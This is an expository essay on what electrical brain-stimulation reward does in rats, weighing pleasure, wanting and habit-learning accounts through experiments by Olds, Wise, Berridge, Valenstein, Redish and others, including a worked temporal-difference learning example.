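Some researchers looked for pleasure in a particular chemical rather than a particular place in the brain. By 1958, Olds had found that chlorpromazine, a drug for psychosis, could stop rats pressing for current at the rear of the hypothalamus. It had very little effect on rats with electrodes at the front, so it was not simply disabling the animals. Chlorpromazine is a neuroleptic, one of a class of drugs that block dopamine receptors. By the 1970s, the neuroscientist Roy Wise suspected that neuroleptics worked by removing the reward.

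In *Dopamine and Reward* (2008), Wise describes the experiments that persuaded him. Rats given the neuroleptic pimozide pressed for brain stimulation at a normal rate for the first few minutes of a session, then slowed down or stopped, as undrugged rats do when the experimenter turns down the current. Wise's group also ran rats down a two-metre alley to a lever, ten times a day. Under a neuroleptic, the rats pressed normally on only the first six runs, ran at full speed on the first seven, and left the starting box promptly on the first eight. Wise took this sequence as a sign of disappointment, because the rats lost interest in the current before they lost the will to go and get it.

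The hypothesis got its name from a food experiment published in 1978. Hungry rats on pimozide pressed for food about 200 times in their first session, the normal number, but stopped earlier in each of the next three drugged sessions. Undrugged rats that got no food for pressing declined similarly, from 200 presses to 100, 50 and 25. Another group received pimozide three times in their home cages, where they could not press, and then pressed eagerly when first tested on the drug. The decline therefore depended on having eaten the food while drugged. Wise and his colleagues proposed that the rats had enjoyed the food less, and called this effect anhedonia, psychiatry's term for an inability to feel pleasure.

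In 1980 Wise connected dopamine with experiences of "pleasure, euphoria, or 'yumminess'", according to Neuroscientifically Challenged's *Sorting out dopamine's role in reward*. His formal statement of 1982 was more cautious, proposing that neuroleptics reduce the motivational arousal that rewards normally produce, which is normally accompanied by pleasure. About two thirds of the commentaries published with that statement disputed the hypothesis or offered an alternative.

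Most critics argued that the drugs impaired movement. Dopamine also controls movement, and its loss causes the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease, so a drugged rat might enjoy its reward as much as ever but struggle to press the lever. Wise replied that such a rat should do badly from the start of a session, whereas his rats began normally. Some leapt out of the test chamber and balanced on top of its walls. Charles Gallistel and colleagues found that after drugged rats gave up on one way of earning stimulation, they began at full strength on another that they had learned earlier.

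The most convincing reply came from an experiment that tested rats when they were free of the drug. Aaron Ettenberg and Carlos Camp trained hungry rats to run down an alley for food, once a day for 30 days. One group found food every time. A second found none on ten of the days, and a third always found food but received the neuroleptic haloperidol on ten of the days. Then the experimenters stopped providing food. Rats that have sometimes found no food during training usually keep running for longer after the food stops, and the haloperidol group kept running just as long as the group that had sometimes found none. Impaired movement could not explain this result, because the haloperidol group received no drug during the test and kept running for longer than the rats that had always found food without the drug.

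These results answer the objection about movement. They show that a reward loses much of its effect on later behaviour when a drug blocks dopamine. But this could happen because the reward no longer strengthens the habit of working for it, whatever the rat feels, so evidence about feeling had to come from people. In the early 1970s, pimozide reduced euphoria in regular amphetamine users who had been injected with 200 milligrams of amphetamine. In two studies in the 1990s, it did not reduce euphoria in healthy volunteers who had swallowed 10 or 20 milligrams. Wise points out that the later studies also used much less pimozide, so they don't fairly test the earlier result.

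In a 1997 interview with *Science*, cited in *Pavlov's dogs, dopamine and drug use* (2015), Wise nevertheless acknowledged that the strong version of his hypothesis was wrong. He no longer believed that pleasure was "proportional to the amount of dopamine floating around in the brain". In 2008 he wrote that the hypothesis had never really been about felt pleasure, which is hard to reconcile with his remark about yumminess. He still held that dopamine is important for motivation and for forming habits, but because stressful events also raise dopamine, he concluded that it can rise without pleasure. *ENX-104* (2025), a depression study of an experimental drug that increases dopamine signalling, similarly allows that dopamine may not directly produce pleasure but links it to motivation and to learning from rewards.

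The retreat was a setback for the idea that dopamine is the brain's pleasure chemical. It matters less for the idea that stimulation is pleasant, which Olds had proposed before anyone connected reward with dopamine. The current could produce pleasure through cells that don't release dopamine.

### From working for it to enjoying it

In a 1956 passage that Thompson quotes, Olds wrote that the lever let him translate the strength of a rat's "desire" (his quotation marks) into a rate of pressing. But measuring desire does not by itself measure enjoyment. His most direct evidence of enjoyment was that the first rat had "an excited and happy look", and he joked that he could tell because he had gone among the rats and learned their language.

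The pleasure view therefore depends on an inference. Rats work for food and for current, and they value both on the same scale. People enjoy food, and rats presumably do too, so rats probably enjoy the current. This is a reasonable first guess, but animals don't always enjoy what they work for. Wise cites a 1968 experiment in which Kelleher and Morse got animals to keep responding when the only result was an electric shock, and few people would conclude that the animals enjoyed the shocks.

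The comparison with food also leaves open whether stimulation is enjoyable. A rat that eats sugar tastes it, assesses its value and learns from the result, and enjoyment could arise at any of these stages. If it arises from the value signal, current that produces the signal should also produce enjoyment. If it arises from the taste, the current could make the rat press the lever without any enjoyment. Conover and Shizgal's results make this a real possibility because they suggest that the current joins the process after the taste has been evaluated, but they don't show where any feeling arises.

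To justify the inference, researchers would need a sign of enjoyment other than how hard the animal works. They would first have to test that sign in people, who can say what they feel, and show that it matches their reports of pleasure even when their effort does not. They would then need evidence that the same brain processes produce the sign in rats, and that rewarding current triggers it. Facial reactions to taste are the best-known candidate, and patients with electrodes in their brains can describe the effect of the current directly. The step from people to rats would still be an argument from analogy, whose strength would depend on how much of the relevant brain circuitry the two species share.

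## The case that stimulation creates drive or wanting

A rat might press a lever thousands of times because it enjoys the stimulation, or because each pulse makes it want another, whether or not it enjoys any of them. Researchers took up the second idea partly because many of the electrodes also made rats eat.

### Rats that ate when the current came on

In *Presidential Column*, Bartoshuk interviews the psychologist Bart Hoebel, who as a graduate student thought of hypothalamic stimulation as "the 8th wonder of the world". When he turned on the current, the rat walked to the food dish and ate.

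In 1962 Hoebel and Philip Teitelbaum, and separately Margules and Olds, reported that electrodes that made rats eat were also rewarding. Margules and Olds, in *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), found that every rat that ate during stimulation also stimulated itself at a high rate, and they couldn't produce the eating without the reward. According to Panksepp's *A study of relations between intracranial self-stimulation and operant behavior* (1967), Hoebel and Teitelbaum found that hungry rats pressed less for stimulation as soon as they were fed through a tube. They also found that the rats pressed more when they anaesthetized the ventromedial nucleus, a nearby part of the hypothalamus that seemed to signal fullness.

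*Electrically elicited behavior in the rat* (Chisholm, 1971) reviews several ways in which rats' eating under stimulation resembled that of hungry rats. When the current came on, rats that were full but slightly thirsty left a drinking tube to perform a task they had learned in order to get food. Rats tolerated more quinine, which is bitter, in their milk when the current was stronger or when they had gone longer without food. Rats that had learned under stimulation which bar to press for food also pressed the correct one after 48 hours without eating.

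But if the current makes a rat hungry, a rat that turns it on is doing the opposite of what drive-reduction theory predicts, as Angermeier and Neill point out in *Biophysics of Intracranial Self-Stimulation*.

The answer could be that short bursts are rewarding and only long ones cause hunger, but Chisholm's results count against this. A rat in Olds's pedal box got at most half a second of current per press, whereas experimenters studying elicited eating typically left the current on for 30 seconds. Angermeier and Neill cite a finding that longer bursts made rats drink more but stimulate themselves more slowly. But when Chisholm let rats choose between stimulation and no stimulation, most slightly preferred long bursts. He also trained rats to press for three-second bursts, which were long enough to make them eat, drink or gnaw. They pressed more when they had something to eat, drink or gnaw,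 so the urge did not make the stimulation less rewarding.

A more promising explanation drops the assumption that an urge to eat must be unpleasant. Hoebel thought the current was "like palatable food in inducing both appetite and reward" (quoted in Castro, Cole and Berridge, 2015, *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*). A mouthful of good food is enjoyable and makes the eater want more. Hoebel suggested that the current strengthened the signal for sweet taste in the brainstem, so that food tasted better.

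Work on monkeys supported a similar view. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, found cells in and near the lateral hypothalamus that responded to food when the monkeys were hungry but not when they were full. Monkeys stimulated themselves in the same region, but less after eating their fill. Rolls and his colleagues concluded that stimulation at some sites is rewarding because it excites cells that normally respond to the sight or taste of food. This explanation wouldn't cover every site, since a large meal hardly changed how much Conover and Shizgal's rats valued the stimulation.

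### Food, water or wood

Hoebel and Miller both assumed that an electrode that made a rat eat was acting on a system for feeding. In 1968 Elliot Valenstein, Verne Cox and Jan Kakolewski published an experiment that cast doubt on this. Earlier experimenters had often given the rat only food, so eating was the obvious thing for it to do. Valenstein's group put large food pellets, a water bottle with a metal drinking tube, and a wooden wedge in the test chamber. When the current came on, some rats ate, some drank, and some gnawed the wood.

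The experimenters then removed whatever a rat had been using and left the current unchanged. A rat that had been eating drank or gnawed instead. According to Chisholm, they could always produce this switch, and the new behaviour was as reliable as the old. Valenstein concluded that the current did not specifically cause hunger or thirst. His group later saw stimulated rats preen their tails, shuffle food about and hoard it, and a separate drive for tail preening seems implausible.

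Valenstein thought the current triggered "prepotent" responses, those the animal was already most inclined to make. Chisholm objected that this was circular, because the only evidence that a response was prepotent was that the current produced it. He also suspected that the screening had influenced the results. If a rat did nothing specific at first, Valenstein's group stimulated it for 30 seconds every five minutes through a 12-hour night. Rats are active at night and would have become hungry and thirsty during the session, so they could have learned to associate the current with eating or drinking.

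The evidence for this suspicion is weak. Valenstein and Cox tested food-deprived rats that were eating during and between bursts of stimulation, and they were as likely to become stimulated drinkers as stimulated eaters. Chisholm himself gave rats practice at drinking while the current was on, but this did not change which behaviour emerged first.

A more serious problem is that one electrode can excite several systems at once. In a McGill doctoral thesis, *Organization of Eating and Drinking Sites in the Lateral Hypothalamus*, Wise measured how much current it took to produce eating and drinking at several sites in each rat. The two sets of sites overlapped considerably but not completely. Where they overlapped, the current might make a rat both hungry and thirsty, so that it would drink once the food was taken away. Valenstein's experiment therefore doesn't rule out specific drives. It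 does show that what a stimulated rat does depends partly on what is in front of it, which in a bare box may be only the lever.

### Deutsch's fading drive

The psychologist J. Anthony Deutsch proposed that each pulse excites two systems in the brain. One reinforces the action the rat has just performed, and the other creates a drive for more current, which makes the rat repeat the action. The drive fades within seconds or minutes unless another pulse renews it. Each press therefore makes another more likely by supplying the drive for it.

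This theory explains why rats such as the first one in Olds and Milner's Skinner box stop pressing so soon after the current is cut. A hungry rat trained with food usually keeps pressing for much longer because it is still hungry when the food stops. On Deutsch's theory, a rat trained with current quickly loses the drive to press, even though it remembers how. Priming works, on this theory, because a free pulse restores the drive and the rat goes back to the lever.

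If the drive fades with time, a rat should lose interest in the lever whether or not it presses. C. I. Howarth and Deutsch reported that rats kept from the lever for a short time after the current stopped were less inclined to press when they could reach it again, as if they had been pressing without reward. Ordinary extinction depends on learning that an action no longer works, and these rats had no chance to learn that. The thirsty rats that chose stimulation over water only if they had been stimulated recently also behaved as Deutsch would predict.

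Olds's maze experiment is a harder test of Deutsch's theory. Olds had wondered whether rats in a small box pressed the pedal out of compulsion, without seeking the current, so he made them run through a maze to reach it. Under Deutsch's theory, the drive should have vanished overnight, and the first run of each day should have stayed slow even after the rat had learned the route. But these first runs became much faster over four days, though the rats had had what Olds called "no pretaste" of the current that day.

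The result rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which only a recent pulse can make a rat work for another, but a fading drive could still be one of several influences. According to Panksepp, the rats running for current were slower on the first run of a day than on the last run of the day before, as one would expect if part of their motivation had faded overnight. Deutsch could also reply that the rats' hunger supplied the missing drive, which has some support from a 1966 experiment by Leo DiCara that Panksepp cites. In that experiment, a signal associated with hypothalamic stimulation became rewarding for rats deprived of food, but not for rats deprived of water.

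Other explanations of fast extinction don't require a special drive. L. J. Herberg found that rats stopped sooner the more extinction sessions they had been through, and he argued that long, unvarying training with current was partly responsible. Panksepp tried to reproduce the effects with food, using a lever that sent liquid food through a tube straight into a rat's mouth. These rats learned quickly, stopped quickly when the food stopped, and started again after a free squirt. They also lost interest during a period when they could not press. The rats that behaved most like self-stimulating rats had as much food as they wanted at other times.

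Panksepp's results suggest that these features come from getting an immediate reward without needing it, and aren't specific to electric current. But they don't show that Deutsch was wrong about the drive, because a squirt of food could also create a brief appetite for more, as the first peanut often does for someone who wasn't hungry.

Larry Stein proposed a less pleasant kind of drive. As Angermeier and Neill describe his theory, the end of each pulse causes a rebound in a punishment system, and the rat presses again to suppress the rebound. This is close to the drive-reduction theorists' "itch" explanation, and the results of Olds's maze experiment are evidence against both for the same reason.

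Charles Gallistel modified Deutsch's theory to allow for a lasting memory of the reward. He ran rats down an alley to a lever and separately varied the free pulses they got before running, called priming, and the stimulation they earned at the end. More priming made them run faster, but the effect wore off within minutes. The size of the reward at the end also affected their speed, and that effect lasted from one run to the next. On this account, the maze rats ran on the first trial of the day because they remembered what was at the end, and ran faster on later trials because each reward also primed them. Pallikaras and Shizgal likewise describe stimulation as leaving an "enduring record of reward intensity". Priming is still good evidence that the current creates a short-lived motivation, but that motivation can't be the whole explanation, because the rats also worked for a remembered reward.

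### Panksepp's SEEKING system

Jaak Panksepp, who had written his master's thesis on these questions, later proposed that mammals share a small set of basic emotional systems, one of which he called SEEKING. As Pallikaras and Shizgal explain, this system produces exploration, approach and "appetitive eagerness", the excitement of expecting something good. Panksepp thought that the medial forebrain bundle was the core of the system and that dopamine neurons energized it. He thought the enjoyment of a reward, once the animal has it, depends on a different part of the brain.

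The theory offers a reason rats would turn on their own hunger. It treats eagerness as a state worth being in, rather than an unpleasant one that an animal tries to end, so a rat would press a lever to produce it even with nothing to eat. The theory also fits how Olds's rats explored the box after their first pulse, which looked much more like searching for something than enjoying something they had found.

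But Panksepp's main evidence that the bundle belongs to a SEEKING system was that animals eagerly stimulate themselves all along it, so the system can't independently explain self-stimulation. Pallikaras and Shizgal add that Panksepp never took account of quantitative measurements, which suggest that the current mainly excites fibres that do not release dopamine.

### Wanting without liking

In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, separate motivation from pleasure more sharply. They argue that reward has several parts, including "liking", the pleasure of receiving something, and "wanting", the motivation to pursue it. They put both words in quotation marks to refer to basic brain processes that may or may not be conscious. Their technical term for "wanting" is incentive salience, which makes a reward,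 or a cue associated with one, attractive and hard to ignore.

"Wanting", or incentive salience, differs from Deutsch's drive because it makes particular things in the animal's surroundings worth pursuing, whereas a drive pushes the animal into action. It also differs from Panksepp's eagerness. In *Pleasures of the brain*, Berridge calls incentive salience "essentially nonhedonic", meaning that it isn't a form of pleasure, however strong it becomes. If stimulation creates "wanting", a rat could press for it thousands of times without enjoying it.

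To test this idea, Berridge needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on how hard an animal works, so he used facial reactions to taste. Human babies smack their lips and rhythmically stick out their tongues when they taste sugar, and they gape and grimace at bitter quinine. In the 1970s Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren adapted the test for rats by delivering fluids into the mouth through an implanted tube. Like babies, rats stick out their tongues when they taste sugar, and they also lick their paws. Quinine makes them gape, rub their chins and wipe their faces.

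Castro and colleagues explain that these reactions are more than reflexes to sweet and bitter. Rats respond to a weak salt solution much as they do to sugar. They gape at very salty water, but if they are short of salt, they show the reactions of enjoyment instead. After sugar has been followed by nausea, they react to it with disgust.

The reactions can also differ from what the animal chooses. In *Ingestive Classics*, a series from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, Grill describes an experiment in which different groups of rats received sugar followed by a drug that causes nausea, a foot shock, or lactose. All of them later avoided the sugar to about the same extent, but only those given the nausea drug showed disgust when it was in their mouths. The others apparently still liked the taste.

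Berridge and Valenstein used the test in 1991 to find out why hypothalamic stimulation makes rats eat. While stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, they measured how much the rats ate and scored their facial reactions to sugar and quinine solutions delivered into the mouth. The rats didn't have to press a lever or choose to drink, so their motivation couldn't affect the facial scores the way it affects pressing or eating. If Hoebel was right that the current made food taste better, the rats should have shown more signs of enjoying the sugar.

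Stimulation made the rats eat more than four times as much but did not increase their positive reactions to sugar. If anything, they showed more disgust. Berridge and Valenstein concluded that the current made rats "want" food without making them "like" it more.

The result is strong evidence against Hoebel's explanation. The current can't simply have prevented the rats from moving their faces, because the signs of disgust tended to increase. It also counts against the idea that stimulation reproduces natural hunger. Rats react more positively to sugar when hungry and less positively when full, an effect Berridge (1991) examined in *Modulation of Taste Affect by Hunger, Caloric Satiety, and Sensory-Specific Satiety*. The stimulated rats had the appetite of hungry rats without the more positive reactions to taste that normally come with hunger.

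Experiments with drugs and brain damage have separated "wanting" and "liking" in other ways. Castro and colleagues describe a drug that made rats eat more without changing their reactions to taste when it was injected into the ventral pallidum, a region at the base of the forebrain. Opioid drugs injected into the rear half of the same region increased both eating and signs of liking. Damage to part of the amygdala had the opposite effect to Berridge and Valenstein's current. When rats with this damage were short of salt, they still showed signs of liking very salty water but no longer sought it out or drank it.

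Berridge and Robinson's theory assigns "wanting" to dopamine. They used a toxin to destroy up to 99% of the dopamine in rats' nucleus accumbens and neostriatum, two forebrain regions that receive it from the midbrain. Rats with this much damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they starve unless someone feeds them, even when food is right in front of them. Yet the rats reacted normally when Berridge and Robinson put sugar or quinine in their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a taste, and the sedative diazepam still made them react more positively to tastes. The work followed an earlier test, *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989). Its results are difficult to reconcile with Wise's original claim that dopamine carries the pleasure of rewards.

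Research on eating now commonly distinguishes liking from wanting. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a 2026 review, describes the two as depending on overlapping but distinct circuits, so people can want food more without enjoying it more. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* still calls the idea that dopamine mediates sensory pleasure a "common brain myth".

### Could the current itself be pleasant?

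Berridge and Valenstein measured how much rats liked sugar during stimulation, not how much they liked the stimulation itself. A rat might enjoy the current even if its reaction to sugar stays the same. Berridge accepts that an electrode could produce "its own subjective pleasure". His main reply is that patients with brain electrodes rarely report intense pleasure, even when they stimulate themselves constantly, and he reads their accounts as describing "wanting" instead.

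He could also reply that facial reactions don't depend on the tongue and brainstem alone, since morphine injected into part of the nucleus accumbens makes rats react more positively to taste. If rewarding current worked by activating a general pleasure system, we might expect it to have a similar effect. This reply assumes that the pleasures of taste and stimulation share a system that the test can detect. Conover and Shizgal's results suggest that the current acts after the brain has evaluated the taste, so it could be pleasant without affecting the face.

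The 1991 experiment showed that stimulation can increase the pursuit of food without increasing the enjoyment of it. To explain self-stimulation, Berridge has to assume that the current does the same for the lever. This is plausible, especially since stimulated rats readily turn from one object to another, but the experiment did not establish it. Shizgal has argued for the opposite view, that the current produces a signal of value, which the animal experiences as pleasure if it attends to the signal.

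Another difficulty is that wanting something may just be expecting to enjoy it. A stimulated rat might eat because the current leads it to expect unusually good food. But the food never turned out to taste better, so a rat that kept eating under stimulation should have learned to expect less.

Berridge and Robinson tried to separate the two ideas more generally, using work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. When an animal's bodily state changes, the value it expects from an action often stays the same until it has tried the reward in the new state. A rat that has learned to press for food may keep pressing as before, even though the food is now worth more or less to it. But the attraction of cues associated with a reward can change as soon as the animal becomes hungry, full or short of salt. Dopamine activity should therefore change immediately if it carries incentive salience, but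 only after the animal has tried the reward again if it carries the kind of expected value that Dickinson and Balleine studied.

In 1998 Berridge and Robinson acknowledged having little evidence to decide between these predictions. Their best evidence was an experiment with male rats that had mated until they lost interest in a female. When a new female appeared behind a screen, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose slightly, and rose further when the rats mated with her. The males had apparently never mated with two females in one day, so Berridge and Robinson argued that the rise didn't come from a learned expectation. But they conceded that the result also fits the pleasure view, since dopamine was highest during mating itself.

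## The case that stimulation stamps in habits

Each pulse of current might strengthen whatever the rat had just done. A rat that stepped on the lever by accident would then be a little more likely to step on it again, and before long it would press steadily without enjoying the current or wanting it. The pleasure and wanting theories both assume instead that the rat presses the lever to get the current.

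In the crudest form of this theory, the rat learns nothing and presses the lever only because the current jerks its leg or sets off a seizure. In another version, based on the learning theories of Edward Thorndike and Clark Hull, the pulse stamps in a link between a stimulus, such as the sight of the lever, and the response of pressing it. More recently, researchers have proposed that dopamine neurons send a teaching signal that raises or lowers the learned value of an action, in which case an electrode would work by producing a false signal.

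### Could the current force the rat to press?

Current in the brain can cause movement. If each pulse made the rat's paw twitch, the counter would record thousands of presses, and the experimenter would mistake spasms for reward-seeking. A hand clenched by the current might even explain why the macaques would not let go of their switch.

Stein and Ray (1959), in *Self-Regulation of Brain-Stimulating Current Intensity in the Rat*, let rats control the strength of the current with two levers. Both levers delivered the same brief burst, but each press on one also raised the current slightly, and each press on the other lowered it. *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* shows the records of two rats, one lasting 360 minutes and the other 240, in which five-minute periods with stimulation alternated with five-minute periods without it. By switching levers now and then, both rats kept the current within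 fairly narrow bounds.

A rat that kept repeating its last movement would have stayed at one lever, and the current would have risen to its maximum or fallen to nothing. If the rats had pressed the levers at random, the current would have drifted farther from its starting point as the session went on. The rats must therefore have been responding to the strength of the current. However, the experiment doesn't rule out a learned habit. A strong burst could have become a cue for going to the lever that lowers the current, and a weak burst a cue for going to the other.

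Rats also limit how long the current lasts when they can control it. Angermeier and Neill cite several experiments in which animals that could start and stop the stimulation kept turning it on and off. According to one of these, they did so at every site that supported self-stimulation. In another, by G. Bower, rats kept the current on for less time when it was stronger. A spasm would more likely have held the lever down longer.

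Another test is to use intermittent schedules, on which most presses earn nothing. In 1955 Murray Sidman and his colleagues rewarded rats with current for every eighth press, or for the first press after an interval that averaged 16 seconds. The rats pressed in a pattern similar to that of rats working for food. But Panksepp writes that researchers still generally believed animals would work for current only on fairly easy schedules, which made the current look like an odd sort of reward.

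Pliskoff, Wright and Hawkins changed the procedure in *Brain Stimulation as a Reinforcer* (1965), using rats with electrodes in the septal area, the medial forebrain bundle or the rear of the hypothalamus. When a rat met the schedule's requirement on a permanent lever, which never delivered current itself, a second lever slid into the box, and every press on the second lever delivered a burst. The rats would now press the permanent lever 200 times to get the second one, or keep working when only a press made after 30 minutes counted. They even learned a schedule that rewarded a press only if they hadn't pressed for the previous three minutes.

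The old procedure had probably made the comparison with food unfair. A food pellet takes time to eat, whereas a burst of current lasts a fraction of a second. Waiting had seemed especially hard for rats working for current, but Panksepp points to a 1958 experiment in which rats working for food also failed to learn to wait long enough if they weren't very hungry. With the procedures better matched, most of the apparent difference between current and food disappeared. And a twitch can't explain why a rat would hold off pressing for three minutes to get more stimulation.

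### Links between stimulus and response

The American psychologist Thorndike developed his theory in the 1890s by watching cats escape from boxes. His law of effect states that a satisfying result strengthens the connection between a situation and the animal's response to it. This happens automatically, so the cat doesn't need any idea of what its action will achieve. Hull built this into a more formal theory. According to the textbook chapter *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition*, the animal in this approach learns a set of muscle movements, whereas Skinner defined a response by its effect, such as getting the lever down.

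Self-stimulation had damaged Hull's idea that a fall in drive strengthens habits, but a theorist could still argue that stimulation strengthens them without any fall in drive. Some researchers thought this was better science than explaining the behaviour by pleasure. Angermeier and Neill quote J. A. Gengerelli and colleagues, who called the appeal to pleasure centres "a conceptual maneuver which is not acceptable" in a neurophysiological theory of learning. In 1989 Norman White, a psychologist at McGill, argued that reward and reinforcement are separate processes. In his account, a reward attracts the animal and may please it, while reinforcement strengthens its memory of what it has just learned and can do so without any conscious feeling.

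Olds's rats ran quickly on their first run of the day, which this theory explains better than Deutsch's fading drive does. A link between the start of a maze and running should last overnight. The theory also fits Wise's experiments with dopamine-blocking drugs.

Priming is harder to explain as habit. A free pulse should strengthen whatever the rat is doing at the time, such as sniffing in a corner, but it sends the rat back to the lever. Rats also stop pressing soon after the current is cut, although thousands of pulses should have produced a very strong habit.

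A defender of the theory could answer both objections. During training, the rat nearly always presses within a second or two of the previous pulse, so the aftereffects of a pulse become part of the situation that triggers pressing. When the current is cut, that cue disappears and the rat stops. A free pulse restores the cue, and the rat starts pressing again. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to distinguish from Deutsch's, since both now predict that a recent pulse will make a rat press.

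The experiment by Pliskoff and his colleagues raises another difficulty. Current never directly followed a press on the permanent lever, so the arrival of the second lever must have become reinforcing in its own right. Panksepp reports that Stein made a tone reinforcing by pairing it with stimulation, but that John Seward and colleagues failed to do the same with a light, and that Gordon Mogenson repeated both procedures and found no effect. To explain the behaviour of Pliskoff's rats, a theory of reinforcement needs some way for the value of the current to pass back to the events that lead up to it.

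### Dopamine as a teaching signal

Computer scientists had worked out such a mechanism for machines. In temporal-difference learning, a program keeps an estimate, called a value, of how much future reward to expect in each situation. After each step it compares its estimate with what happened. The difference is the reward prediction error, written δ:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the value of the situation the program has left, and V(next) is the value of the one it has entered. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program then corrects its old estimate by adding a fraction of the error, η × δ, where η is the learning rate.

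Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and is always followed by a reward of 1. At first the error occurs at the reward. Once the program has learned that the light is worth 1, the reward produces no error, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The error now occurs when the light comes on. With γ at 0.9 and a value of about 0 before the light, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the reward then doesn't come, the error is −1.

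Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found a similar pattern in monkeys. Dopamine neurons fired in a burst when a monkey got an unexpected reward, but after training they fired at the cue instead of the reward. When an expected reward didn't come, the neurons briefly stopped firing. In 1996 Read Montague and colleagues connected these recordings with temporal-difference learning and proposed that dopamine carries the prediction error.

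Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, explains the idea with a soda machine. If you pay for one soda and get two, you will be more willing to use the machine again, and if you get none, less willing. If you get the one you paid for, you have nothing to learn, but you still enjoy the drink. Pleasure and the teaching signal can therefore occur separately, at least in theory. A pulse that imitated the signal would make a rat value pressing more highly even if the rat felt nothing from the pulse.

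Teaching is harder to separate from wanting. McClure, Daw and Montague describe models in which the same error signal both teaches an animal to predict rewards and biases its choice of action. Redish's *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* likewise compares Berridge and Robinson's incentive salience to the learned value of a situation the animal can reach. In his model, an animal needs dopamine to learn what to want, but dopamine isn't itself wanting. In practice, the two differ in timing, because a teaching signal changes what the animal does on later occasions, whereas a burst of wanting can change what it does at once.

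### Redish's runaway value

Redish, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, published his model in 2004 to explain addiction to cocaine and similar drugs. A natural reward stops producing dopamine once the animal expects it, but a drug acts on the dopamine system chemically and goes on producing it. Redish represented this extra dopamine as an amount D that the brain can't learn to predict. Leaving aside how he discounts for delay, the error becomes:

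δ = max{r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D}

The instruction to take the larger of the two quantities means that the error can never fall below D. Take a natural reward of 1 with nothing of value after it, a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 0. On the first trial the error is 1, so the value rises to 0.1. On the second trial the error is 0.9 and the value rises to 0.19. The steps keep shrinking as the value approaches 1. Now add an artificial signal of D = 0.5:

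| Trial | Error, natural reward | Value afterwards | Error with artificial signal | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 5.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50.48 |

From the twelfth trial on, the error stays at 0.5, so each trial adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the value, which grows without limit. Without the floor, D would only be added to the error. The value would then settle at 1.5 and the error would shrink to zero as usual, so the drug would act like a somewhat larger natural reward.

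Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values really grow without bound, because the brain compensates for repeated drug use. He also ran a version in which each dose made dopamine 1% less effective. In the example above, that change would make the value level off at a little over 5, still several times the value of the natural reward. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) later adapted the model to artificial agents in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

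Redish's equations describe drugs, and whether they also describe an electrode depends on where the current acts. If the current makes dopamine neurons fire no matter how well the animal predicts the pulse, it adds to the prediction error, δ, and the learned value could keep growing. If it acts earlier, on the reward signal, it adds to the reward term, r, and the brain could learn to expect the current as it learns to expect food.

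Experiments with self-stimulating rats suggest that the value of pressing doesn't grow without limit. One of Olds's rats pressed about 5,000 times a day for 15 days. At 0.05 a press, that would have added 3,750 to the value of pressing, in units where the natural reward is worth 1. No sugar solution could compete with that, yet Conover and Shizgal's rats turned down moderate stimulation for sugar. The model also predicts that rats will become less sensitive to the number of presses an artificial reward requires as they gain experience with it. Hursh and Natelson's rats were more sensitive to the number of presses required for stimulation than for food, although they needed the food to live, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

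### Tests with drugs

The model's predictions about drugs have held up somewhat better, though not well. It predicts that a trained animal will show two surges of dopamine, one at the cue and another at the drug itself. Researchers have seen both in rats taking cocaine, but Redish notes that they occur in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, which complicates the evidence. *Disordered gambling*, a review of behavioural addiction, adds that tests in people have given less clear results.

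A second surge doesn't by itself show that the drug's value keeps growing, and a 2010 experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests it doesn't. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. On Redish's model, the remaining lever should have gained value, since even a small dose produces a positive error. If rats instead learn what dose to expect, the lever should have lost value because it delivered less cocaine than before. Redish acknowledges that the results did not fit his model.

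The most direct test uses blocking, an effect Leon Kamin described in the 1960s. If a light already predicts food and the experimenter adds a tone, the animal learns little about the tone, because the food is fully expected and there is no prediction error to learn from. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes matching results in dopamine neurons, which did not respond when no reward followed a blocked cue but fired when one did, because the reward was a surprise. A drug that always produces a positive error should prevent blocking, since the animal would keep learning about every new cue.

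When Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tried this with cocaine in 2007, they found normal blocking. But cocaine may be a poor choice for the test. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, point out that it slows the removal of dopamine and actually inhibits the firing of dopamine neurons, whereas nicotine increases the brief bursts that are supposed to carry the error. (Optogenetics later let experimenters produce such bursts without a drug.)

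Jaffe and his colleagues used 134 rats, some rewarded with food and some with nicotine. Over ten days, rats in the blocking groups learned that one cue, a light or a tone, came with the reward. For four more days, the second cue accompanied the first. Control rats also received the second cue with the reward, but they had not learned that the first cue predicted it. The experimenters then gave the rats two levers, one of which turned on the second cue, and measured the share of presses on that lever. A rat that had learned nothing about the second cue should press each lever half the time.

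With food, the share was 69% in the control group and 59% in the blocking group, which is the expected effect. With nicotine, it was 55% and 57%. This lack of a difference is poor evidence for Redish because neither nicotine group's share was reliably above 50%. The control rats had apparently learned almost nothing about the second cue, so there was little learning to block.

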